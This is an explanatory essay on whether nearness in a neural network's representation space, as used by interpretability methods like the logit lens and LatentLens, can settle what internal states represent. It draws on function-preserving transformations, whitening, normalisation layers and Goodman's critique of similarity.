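# Can nearness in representation space settle what a neural network's internal states represent?

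## Embeddings, distance and what it is for a state to be about something

A neural network is a computing system that learns a task from examples and processes information as lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, often try to find out what one of these lists represents by looking at which other lists lie close to it. If the closest ones come from sentences about Paris, they take the list to represent Paris. This inference bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind: what makes an internal state of any system about one thing and not another? Whether closeness can answer that question, or can at most offer a clue, depends on what closeness is and on what an answer would have to contain.

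### Vectors, layers and distance

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how neural networks work. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. It begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token it is given. At this stage the token "bank" has the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. Later layers add information from the surrounding tokens, so the two lists become different.

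A vector is a fixed-length list of numbers. An embedding is the vector that a network assigns to an input, or to part of one, at a given layer. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token, which fix a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same arithmetic works in it. Representation space is the space whose points are all the vectors a given layer can produce. Its name does not establish that those vectors represent anything. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers sometimes call any intermediate pattern of activity a "representation", whether or not standing for something is clearly its function.

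Three measures of closeness recur. Take the vectors a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3).

- Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the difference in each position, add the squares, take the square root. Between a and c the differences are 1 and 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.41.
- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For a and c it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24.
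- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors. Both a and c have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors and ignores how long they are.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| a and c | 1.41 | 24 | 0.96 |

Euclidean distance makes c the nearer neighbour of a, while the other two measures favour b, so which point is nearer depends on the measure. Nearness here means small distance, or high similarity, under a stated measure. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a single similarity score between two texts can mix sameness of meaning, looser relatedness, paraphrase, relevance and plain overlap of words.

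### Reading labels off neighbours

The simplest way to interpret a vector is to compare it, by cosine similarity, with every entry in the model's input embedding table and list the closest words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *LatentLens* that these words "serve as 'labels'". Researchers have used them to interpret image patches and speech converted into a language model's vectors.

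The "logit lens" is a closely related method. A language model ends with an output matrix W, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of its final vector with each of these to get scores, called logits. It then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state h, a vector from an intermediate layer, and ranks the vocabulary by the scores in Wh. Suppose h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three words, with output vectors (2, 1) for "Paris", (1, 2) for "London" and (−1, 0) for "banana". The scores are 5, 4 and −2, which give probabilities of about 73% for "Paris", 27% for "London" and under 0.1% for "banana", so a researcher would label this state "Paris".

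In practice the ranking changes with depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the usual pattern, in which diffuse guesses in early layers narrow towards the final output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the method failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also found that the outputs were hard to interpret even where the method seemed to succeed, because the same feature may take a different form at different layers. The paper's remedy, the tuned lens, learns to translate each layer's vectors into the format of the last layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this translation can hide the intermediate steps that researchers hoped to see, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction.

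Krojer and colleagues treat listing neighbours and the logit lens as versions of one scheme. Each candidate description has a reference vector, a similarity function scores the state against every reference vector, and the highest-scoring descriptions are the interpretation. Their own method, LatentLens, uses different reference vectors. They ran nearly three million image captions through a language model, stored the token vectors at eight layers, and compared other states with these by cosine similarity. Each matching token therefore comes with the caption it appeared in. For one patch of a picture of a building, the best match was the token "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, so the reader can see that the word means floors, not tales.

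Krojer and colleagues tried the three methods on 15 vision-language models, which turn patches of an image into vectors that a language model can process. GPT-5 acted as judge. It saw the image with the patch marked, read the top five words, and decided whether at least one of them fitted. On average it counted 68% of the image vectors as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the table of input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. They conclude that the older methods underestimate how interpretable these vectors are, and that may well be right. But the test was lenient, since a word also counted if it named something elsewhere in the image. The labels can also differ in kind as well as in quality. On an image that contained written text, LatentLens labelled one vector "couch", a word in that text, while the logit lens labelled it "potato". Neither label is a mistake. The logit lens uses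 the output matrix, which scores candidates for the next token, and "potato" is a plausible word to follow "couch".

### Borrowed labels

Each of these methods outputs a word or sentence that a person can read. If someone deleted the words from the table and left the rows numbered, the computation and all the distances would stay the same, but the result would be "row 1, then row 2", which nobody would call an interpretation. Restoring the words restores the interpretation because the reader already knows what "Paris" means. Nearness passed an interpretation from the reference vector to the state, but something else must have supplied that interpretation.

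The output vector for "Paris" is the one whose high score leads the model to print those five letters. This pairing is a fact about the network rather than the researcher's choice, which makes the logit lens better justified than a list of labels attached by hand. But the pairing only links a row to a string of characters, and no arithmetic on the output matrix can link that string to the city. Millière and Buckner connect this gap with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's "grounding problem" of 1990, in which someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary alone goes from symbol to symbol and never reaches the things they stand for. Some philosophers reply that a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, through chains of use that lead back to the city itself. If they are right, the label "Paris" does refer to the city, but its reference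 comes from those chains of use rather than from distances in representation space.

These methods also return nearest neighbours for every vector, even one of random noise, which is why the LatentLens experiment needed a judge. The judge used the picture and its command of English to decide whether a label fitted, and in a check of 1,020 cases, human annotators substantially agreed with it. The 68% therefore measures how often a reader can make sense of a vector's neighbours, not how often the vector represents what those neighbours name.

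### A vector near "Paris"

Let v be a vector from a middle layer of a language model. Its nearest neighbour is "Paris", by a wide margin, and behind it come "France", "London" and "Rome". What is v about? At least four answers fit:

- the city, as in "the treaty was signed in Paris";
- the word, as in "'Paris' has five letters", or in a state whose whole effect is to make that word likely to come next;
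- capital cities in general, of which Paris happens to be the most typical example in the training text;
- a person of that name, such as the prince who carried Helen off to Troy.

Williams and colleagues remark that a network's states might represent objects or properties, or whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a one-word label cannot distinguish the two. A single token can also be part of a longer name, here perhaps the Paris Agreement on climate.

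More neighbours would help. "Seine" and "Louvre" further down the list favour reading "Paris" as the city, "Helen" and "Hector" favour the prince, and whole captions did settle which kind of stories the building had. This reasoning is sound, but it works because the researcher knows what the Seine is and who Hector was. Every neighbour that narrows the possibilities is therefore another label whose meaning the researcher supplies.

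### Content, correctness and error

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle and its content, which the question "what is v?" conflates. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a vector or a direction in representation space, and the content is what that state represents. Williams and colleagues find that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content. Position, length and neighbours are properties of the vehicle. The content determines what would make the state correct or incorrect.

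The standard makes the choice between the four readings matter. Suppose a sentence about the Trojan prince produces v. The network has made a mistake if v represents the city, but not if v represents the prince. The vector has the same entries and neighbours in both cases.

Causal theories try to derive such a standard from a state's causes, but they have trouble accounting for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) introduces them with the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. If a state is triggered by dogs and also by horses in poor light, we would like to say that it means dog and that its responses to horses are errors. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means dog-or-horse-in-poor-light, and its responses to horses are correct. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry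 Fodor made central to the subject. A theory that cannot solve it leaves no room for mistakes, and a state that cannot be mistaken hardly represents anything.

Fodor gave his answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the asymmetric dependency theory. On this theory, horses trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, horses would too, but dogs would still trigger it if horses stopped. The state means the thing on which the other links depend. A rival family of theories appeals to function. On these theories, the state means dog if evolution or learning preserved it because it helped in dealing with dogs, and a horse that sets it off has caused a malfunction. These theories face a version of the same difficulty. A frog snaps at small dark moving things and so catches flies. It is unclear whether selection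 favoured the frog's detector for finding flies or, on the rival reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, for finding black dots, which are flies often enough to keep the frog fed.

Distances between vectors do not settle whether a network has misrepresented its input. An image network might assign a horse in poor light a vector in the middle of those it assigns to dogs in daylight. We could say that the network has misrepresented the horse as a dog, or that the whole cluster stands for dogs-or-dim-horses and the new vector is correctly placed. Both descriptions fit every distance in the space equally well. Preferring the first requires a standard of correctness from outside the space, such as the job that training shaped the cluster to do.

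Millière and Buckner describe how evidence from inside the network becomes useful once a standard is available. Suppose a language model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads grammatical number off the hidden state, and it classifies the state as plural. The researcher then alters the state so that the probe classifies it as singular, changing the rest of the state as little as possible, and lets the model continue. If the model now produces a singular verb, there is some reason to think that the state misrepresented the subject and that this caused the error. But the test presupposes that the state has the function of tracking number, and Millière and Buckner state explicitly that decoding and intervention do not establish this by themselves.

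### Grounding and evidence

Nearness might ground a state's content, which means making the state have that content, or it might only be evidence, which means giving someone a reason to believe the state has it. A French passport, for example, is evidence that its holder is a citizen of France, but what makes the holder a citizen is birth, descent or naturalisation. Williams and colleagues are asking about the ground when they ask what makes a state represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

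The difference between nearness as evidence of a state's content and nearness as what grounds that content is clearest in cases of error. Evidence can mislead, but if nearness to "Paris" grounded the content of v, it could never mislead, because there would be no further fact to be misled about. Interpretability researchers treat what their lenses show as fallible evidence. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for people without technical training, cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer and not what the model uses: later layers may overwrite the word that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model does rely on may never rank near the top. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) applied lenses to components throughout language models and found that the places where a behaviour is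 most visible need not be the places where intervention changes it most. Krojer and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not study whether their interpretations bear on what the model goes on to do. All three leave open that a label could be readable but wrong about the state's role in the network, which matters if, as many philosophers hold, content depends partly on use.

Nearness need not be weak evidence of what a state represents. If training tends to place states with similar causes and similar effects close together, then nearness is a sign of whatever does determine content, and it is easy to check. Experiments are needed to show how reliable this sign is, and the answer may differ between models and between layers.

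### Three claims in one inference

"v lies near 'Paris', so v represents Paris" packs together claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that v and its neighbour are alike in content. This doesn't specify what either of them is about, and it could be true of two states in a network that no one has managed to interpret. It could also be true of "Paris" and "London", which name different cities.

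The transfer claim, that v has the same content as its neighbour, is stronger, and likeness alone does not establish it. If every small step through representation space preserved content, a long enough chain of steps would give "London" and even "banana" the same content as "Paris". A cut-off would stop the chain, but anyone who proposes one has to say where it falls and why. Another rule gives v the content of the nearest reference vector, but then v's content depends on which references are included. If the captions that mention Paris were removed from a collection like the one behind LatentLens, the same vector might be labelled "France", although nothing in the network had changed. This dependence is unremarkable if the label is only evidence of v's content, since evidence varies with the instrument, but it is hard to accept in an account of what grounds that content. The logit lens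 avoids this objection because its reference vectors belong to the network, but anyone who uses it to assign content still has to explain why the highest-scoring word should give the state's present content and not merely its likely effect on the next token.

The strongest claim is that v is about a particular thing, the city of Paris. Even a successful transfer does not establish this unless the neighbour is itself about the city, and not about the word, the prince or capitals in general. One could try to show that by looking at the neighbour's own neighbours, but this would require the same assumption about them, then about their neighbours, and so on.

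## How the choice of distance measure changes what counts as near

Which of two points is nearer to a third can depend on whether we use Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Choosing one, say cosine, leaves a deeper problem, because the answer can also depend on the layer's coordinates. A layer's vectors affect the output only through the weights applied to them, so someone can change the vectors and adjust those weights to match without changing any output.

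### Same outputs, different neighbours

Suppose a layer produces the vector h, and the next step multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get Wh. Let D be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, D⁻¹, undoes. If we replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, the next step still computes (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh. If the rest of the network depends on h only through Wh, the network's output stays the same for every input. A change to h that the next weights undo in this way is a function-preserving transformation.

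Take three vectors, q = (1, 1), x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 3), and let the output weights be W = (2, 1), so that the output is twice the first entry plus the second. Let D triple the first entry of each vector. The vectors become (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 3), and W becomes (2/3, 1) to keep the outputs the same.

| | Before stretching | After stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of q and x | 0.71 | 0.95 |
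| Cosine similarity of q and y | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Outputs for q, x and y | 3, 2, 5 | 3, 2, 5 |

The stretch has changed q's nearest neighbour from y to x. It can also change which points are nearer under Euclidean distance. The point z = (2, 1) starts at distance 1 from q, closer than y at distance 2, but after the stretch z is at distance 3 and y is still at 2. Matrices that stretch some directions more than others can cause such changes, but rotations and reflections cannot, because they preserve all lengths and angles.

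An ordinary network can produce this stretch. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Tripling a unit's incoming weights triples its output, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the change. Applying a matrix that mixes several entries usually requires an extra linear step after the ReLU.

The output layer of a language model has the same freedom. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how multiplying the output vectors of all the words by an invertible matrix, and the final hidden states by its inverse transpose, leaves every dot product between an output vector and a state unchanged. In the earlier example, the state was (2, 1), with output vectors (2, 1) for "Paris" and (1, 2) for "London". Tripling the first entry of the state and dividing the first entry of each output vector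 by three leaves the scores at 5 and 4, so the model still gives "Paris" a probability of about 73%. But the cosine similarity of "Paris" and "London" rises from 0.80 to 0.91, and that of the state and "Paris" falls from 1 to 0.68. At the final layer, then, the logit lens would still rank the words in the same order, because it uses the dot product, but a list of neighbours ranked by cosine similarity could change.

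Some structure survives every invertible D. Points on a line stay on a line, and if a linear classifier could separate two groups of vectors before the change, another can do so afterwards. Angles and nearest neighbours, however, may change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports a related theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

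### How far the neighbours move

The algebra shows that neighbours can change, but not how many would. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the effect in two image classifiers, one trained on Digits (small images of handwritten numerals) and one on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). Cain multiplied a hidden layer's vectors by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the final classifier. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine similarity between two images' vectors changed by an average of 0.13 on Digits and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

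Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the stretching, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists. The index was about 0.72 in both experiments. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, but that overstates the change. Two lists of ten that share eight items score only 0.67, so the typical loss was between one and two neighbours in ten. Stronger stretching had a larger effect. When the matrix stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37% of the CIFAR-10 images got a new nearest neighbour.

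This is a small single-author preprint, and it tests only layers that a linear classifier reads. The size of the effect also depends on the matrices Cain chose to insert. The numbers measure how much a stretch of a given strength changes which points are neighbours, not how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with almost any arrangement of hidden vectors. They also altered the hidden activity of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, so that its values for 1,024 training images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

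In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked out where this freedom comes from in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The function-preserving changes they studied all reduce to rescaling units, duplicating them and adding new ones. Duplication can change distances even when units cannot be rescaled. Nine copies of a unit, each with a ninth of its outgoing weight, contribute nine times as much to every dot product between hidden vectors as the original unit, which affects cosines in the same way as stretching that unit's activation threefold. Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero affects every distance without changing the network's output.

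Theiss and colleagues prove that adding enough units to a ReLU network can bring its pattern of similarities arbitrarily close to perfect correlation, or perfect anti-correlation, with any chosen pattern, without changing the function the network computes. The result holds when the number of inputs probed is small enough relative to the number of entries in each input. By their bound, 44 extra units are enough for ten inputs, and nearly half a million are enough for a thousand. A neat arrangement of a few examples is therefore the easiest to produce without changing what the network computes.

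### When training fixes the angles

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that a detail of training can determine whether cosine similarity is meaningful. The paper studied matrix factorisation, a linear method common in recommender systems. A table X records which users chose which items. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of XA is a user's vector, each row of B is an item's vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether that user will choose that item.

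Training also includes regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that discourages the model from fitting noise. One version penalises the product ABᵀ, and another penalises XA and B separately. For example, with only one dimension, the user's number and the item's number might have to multiply to 6. A penalty on the square of the product is 36 whether the numbers are 6 and 1 or 2 and 3, so it doesn't favour either pair. A penalty on the sum of the two squares is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second, and it is lowest, at 12, when both numbers equal √6.

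With many dimensions, the penalty on the product lets each dimension stretch for items and shrink for users by any factor without changing the predictions, so the cosines become arbitrary. Steck and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with as many dimensions as items, where one permitted scaling makes the cosine of any two different items exactly zero, so each item resembles only itself. Separate penalties on users and items allow only rotations, which do not affect cosines.

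The penalty on the product corresponds to training with random gaps in the input and often predicts new data better, which makes the choice between penalties difficult in practice. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, different permitted scalings produced very different maps of item similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, though Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The proofs also do not show whether the unique cosines, where they exist, best match similarity in meaning.

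### Do close sentence vectors behave alike?

Nearness in trained networks might still go with similar behaviour, whatever the mathematics permits. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested this on four models of the BERT family, which turn a text into one vector per token. They made three vectors for each sentence: the average over its tokens, the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and the vector of one random token. They measured the cosines between these vectors, then trained linear classifiers on each kind for 216 language tasks.

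In RoBERTa, the average vector and the special-token vector were close together but performed very differently. On a task about whether a word such as "themselves" agrees in number with the noun it refers back to, the average vector scored 0.83 and the special-token vector 0.35. In Electra, the two vectors were almost at right angles, yet they scored 0.98 and 0.94. Nastase and Merlo also trained a system to detect the phrase structure of sentences from one kind of vector and tested it on the others. With Electra's vectors, the system still performed well, so both kinds contained the information in much the same form.

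A linear classifier can give a large weight to a few useful entries and ignore the rest. Cosine gives every entry the same weight, so a few entries with large values can dominate it even if they are useless for the task. This explains how both results are possible, but it may not be what happened here. The experiment compares different vectors for the same sentence. It does not cover comparisons between sentences, generative models, or models tuned to place similar sentences together. Within those limits, it is evidence against using cosine to measure how much information two vectors share.

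*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared the cosine similarity of BERT's embeddings with human judgements of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while a cosine threshold tuned on other examples classified only 25% that way. Cosine similarity partly reflected how often a word occurred in the training text.

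### The argument against grounding

Suppose we stretch one layer's representation space enough to change which states are neighbours, then adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. The altered network gives the same output as the original for every input. If networks that compute the same function have states with the same content, then the stretching changed a state's neighbours without changing its content, so the neighbours did not ground that content.

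The premise about function is open to dispute. Two pupils can both answer "12" to 5 + 7, one by adding and the other from memory, and it would be odd to say that the same thing happened in their heads. Someone who thinks that content depends on internal organisation can likewise argue that two networks with the same outputs may represent different things.

But the argument needs only a weaker premise. After a stretch, each new state Dh arises from the same inputs as h did, and the next step still receives Wh. Unlike the pupils, whose intermediate steps differ, the two networks differ only in the scale of one layer. To reject the argument, a defender of grounding has to hold that content can change even when every cause of a state and every effect on later processing stays the same. Since content sets the standard of correctness, one network could then be wrong about an input that the other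 gets right, though nothing in their processing or behaviour would show it. That position is consistent, but it is hard to see a reason to accept it.

A better objection is that the two networks would not behave alike in every situation. Braun and colleagues found that several function-preserving expansions of their trained networks lost accuracy faster when random noise disturbed the weights. Further training would also make the two networks' outputs differ. If someone trains only the final weights W and takes one small step to correct the output for q, the output for another input changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with q. In the worked example, this product is 1 for x and 4 for y before the stretch, and 9 for x and 12 for y after it. So the geometry affects how training on one input changes the outputs for others. A theory that ties content to what a network would learn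 next could use this fact, but it would have to explain why the content of a finished model, whose weights no longer change, depends on training it will never receive.

The case is different when the network itself computes the distance, as it may with attention scores, because a transformation that preserves the network's function must also preserve that distance's effect.

### Letting training choose

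Another reply is that, although many geometries are possible, training favors some over others. Braun and colleagues prove that in their linear networks, the smallest-weight solutions to a task all share the same pattern of similarities, which reflects the task's structure. The penalties on weight size that engineers commonly use favor these solutions, as does a need to withstand noise in the weights. A need to withstand noise in the inputs or to be accurate on new data does not. Theiss and colleagues extend the result, under certain conditions, to ReLU networks, where keeping the weights as small as possible removes idle units and gives each remaining feature a weight that matches its contribution to the output.

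This is probably the best explanation of why nearness is so often informative. It may also help explain Maiorca's finding, in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), that angles between states tend to persist across separately trained networks whose raw coordinates do not match. But "smallest" can be defined in more than one way. Braun and colleagues show that minimising the weights generally gives different patterns from minimising the hidden activity together with the output weights. Real training need not reach either minimum. Where the result of Theiss and colleagues does apply, a feature's contribution to the output determines its weight in the geometry, so nearness is a sign of what the network computes. That is a reason to trust nearness as evidence of what the network's states represent, but something else must make them represent it.

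### Whitening and the causal inner product

An analyst can also fix the coordinates after training by whitening, which rescales the space so that a collection of states varies equally in all directions. If Σ is the matrix that records how the entries of the states vary together, whitening replaces the dot product uᵀv with uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Transforming the states by D turns Σ into DΣDᵀ, so the new product becomes uᵀDᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹Dv, which equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Cain recommends whitening as a standard set of coordinates because the product doesn't depend on D.

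However, Σ depends on the collection. Let q, x and y be the same three vectors as before. If the two entries vary equally over one set of texts, whitening changes no angles and y is nearer to q. If the first entry has only a ninth of the variance of the second over another set, whitening stretches it threefold relative to the second and x is nearer, even though the network is the same. One could choose the training data as the right collection, but the content would then depend on that data as well as on the geometry. Whitening also magnifies directions that hardly vary. In Cain's Digits network the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the direction with the least variance about 49 times as much as the one with the most, whether or not it carried useful information. An idle unit of the kind Theiss and colleagues describe would also be given full weight.

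Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that is more plausibly a property of the model itself. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. Their "causal inner product" makes the directions for separable concepts perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this amounts to whitening with the covariance of the model's output vectors over its vocabulary. The measure needs no sample of texts, but it depends on the vocabulary and on how much weight each word is given.

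The evidence that this geometry is special is mixed. Park and colleagues report experiments with LLaMA-2 that support their choice. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. This is not very surprising, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

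*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested one use of the measure by transferring concept directions between languages in 17 models, with and without whitening. Whitening by the true covariance beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time. Whitening that stretched by the same amounts in random directions beat the plain rotation 51.0% of the time, so the true directions added no measurable benefit. This null result concerns transfer between languages and does not refute the theorem about separable concepts.

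The causal inner product is justified by the fact that it puts concepts at right angles when we already know that they can vary independently. We use facts about concepts to choose this distance, so it can hardly be what gives the states those concepts in the first place.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compares states by the probabilities they give to the next token, using a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Function-preserving transformations do not change these distances, because they leave the probabilities unchanged. But two states then count as near because they lead to similar predictions, so any content that this nearness settles comes from the predictions.

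### Normalisation layers

Modern language models contain steps that rule out many of these transformations. A common one, RMS normalisation, divides a vector by a measure of its length before the next weights are applied. Tripling the first entry lengthens x = (1, 0) by a factor of 3, q = (1, 1) by about 2.24 and y = (1, 3) by about 1.34. After the division, a single matrix can restore any two of these vectors but not all three. If the states vary in all directions, the only linear changes that the next weights can undo are rotations, reflections and a uniform change of scale, which leave every cosine unchanged. The neighbour-flip example therefore fails for vectors taken just before such a step, a case that Cain's experiments did not cover.

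Normalization's protection against rescaling depends on where the researcher measures distance. After the normalizing division, the network usually multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Tripling that factor and dividing the following weights by three can change the measured distances without changing the network's output. Hidden ReLU units elsewhere in the network can also be rescaled.

With layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, the cosine between two vectors can also change without affecting the network's outputs, because normalisation first subtracts the average of a vector's entries. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 9, 10) and (9, 11, 10), with a cosine of 0.99. Subtracting the average gives back the original vectors, so a network that always normalises vectors before using them produces the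 same outputs. A researcher can avoid this problem by subtracting the average before measuring the cosine, but has to know that the network subtracts it too.

With these precautions, some layers of some networks have angles between states that no linear transformation can change without changing the network's function, so the argument from stretching does not apply to them. Anyone who claims that these angles ground content still has to explain why two states separated by a small angle should be about similar things.

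## Why similarity needs a respect

Suppose that a layer does fix the angles between its states, and that the state for "Paris" is nearer to the state for "London" than to the state for "banana". Things can be alike in some respects and not in others. "Paris" and "London" both name capitals, "Paris" and "Lyon" both name places in France, and "London" and "banana" both have six letters. A distance is a single number, so even if we read nearness as similarity, it doesn't specify the respect in which Paris and London are more alike. Philosophers and psychologists were asking whether similarity means anything without a specified respect decades before anyone asked what BERT's vectors represent.

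### Goodman's complaint

Nelson Goodman argued against bare similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay of the early 1970s. The essay, translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman 2020), tries several definitions and rejects each. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. If they are more similar the more properties they share, every pair is equally similar, as a count below shows. The first point is ancient. *Similarity* (2010), a post on classification in science from the blog Evolving Thoughts, quotes Plato's *Protagoras*, where a speaker remarks that even white resembles black in some way.

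A claim of similarity therefore conveys little until someone specifies a respect, meaning the property or dimension in which the two things are compared. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owners care about where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose. Often the person comparing also has to decide how much each respect matters. If one glass holds water, a second hydrochloric acid and a third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye, the first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but for someone who is thirsty the first and third are more alike.

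Motion is also relative, but physics can still use it because a claim about motion is complete once we say what the thing moves relative to. Goodman thinks that saying how two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. If we say that Paris and London are alike in both being capitals, "alike" adds nothing to saying that both are capitals. He makes the same point about letters. A printed "a" looks more like a "d" than like an "A", so overall resemblance does not sort marks into letters. We could say that all a's are alike in being a's, but that only means that all a's are a's.

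Anyone who infers what a vector represents from its neighbours faces a dilemma. If we say the vector is like its neighbour in that both represent the city of Paris, we have assumed the content we were trying to infer. If we say only that the two are alike overall, we still don't know whether they share a topic, a grammatical role, a likely next word or something nobody has a name for.

### Resemblance and representation

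Goodman also had an argument that does not depend on the vagueness of "similar". In *Languages of Art* (1968) he points out that resemblance is reflexive (everything resembles itself) and symmetric (if one thing resembles another, the second resembles the first). Representation is neither. A portrait may represent the Duke of Wellington, but the Duke does not represent the portrait, and the portrait does not normally represent itself. The essay on similarity adds cases of near-perfect likeness. One dime is not a picture of another, a girl does not represent her twin sister, and two prints from the same negative are not pictures of each other.

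A symbol can refer to something and resemble it without being a picture of it. Goodman's example is a page that begins with the phrase "the final seven words of this page" and ends with the same seven words. The opening phrase refers to the closing one and matches it exactly, but is not a picture of it. It refers to the closing phrase because of what its words mean, and would still refer to the last seven words on the page if they were different.

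Euclidean distance and cosine similarity are symmetric, and every vector is maximally near to itself. Representation need not be symmetric or reflexive, so it cannot be the same relation as nearness. Few researchers claim that a vector represents whatever it lies near, which Goodman's argument would refute. Most claim instead that a vector has the same content as its neighbour. The argument does not refute this, because having the same content is also symmetric and reflexive. It does apply to the question of what makes either state about the city. The city is not a point in representation space, and no symmetric relation between two vectors can explain why one of them is about something outside that space. An account could add a directed relation, such as a causal chain from the city to the state, but then the causal chain, rather than nearness, would explain why the state is about the city.

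### Four words and sixteen predicates

The physicist Satosi Watanabe turned the point about shared properties into a theorem in the 1960s. His "ugly duckling theorem" shows that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if we measure similarity by counting shared properties.

A predicate sorts the four words "Paris", "London", "Lyon" and "banana" into those it is true of and those it is not. If we count predicates only by the words they select, there is one for each possible selection. "Names a capital" selects "Paris" and "London", and "has six letters" selects "London" and "banana". Some selections, such as "Paris" and "banana" alone, have no short English name, but "is either 'Paris' or 'banana'" picks them out exactly. Each word is either in a selection or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates.

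A predicate true of both "Paris" and "London" must select those two words and can include or leave out each of the other two, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 such predicates: the pair alone, the pair with "Lyon", the pair with "banana", and all four words. The same reasoning applies to any pair, so every pair shares exactly four predicates. Exactly four predicates are also false of both members of any pair, so counting shared absences does not distinguish the pairs either. With n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. Goodman gives the same arithmetic for classes of things, and notes that including properties of properties would change the numbers but not the conclusion.

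Some pairs of words are more alike than others only if the predicates have unequal weights. The table compares three pairs, and each pair's score is the sum of the weights of the predicates that both words share. "Names a city" is true of every word except "banana".

| Predicates with weight 1 (all others 0) | Paris and London | Paris and Lyon | London and banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| all sixteen | 4 | 4 | 4 |
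| "names a city", "names a capital" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "names a city", "names a place in France" | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "has six letters" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

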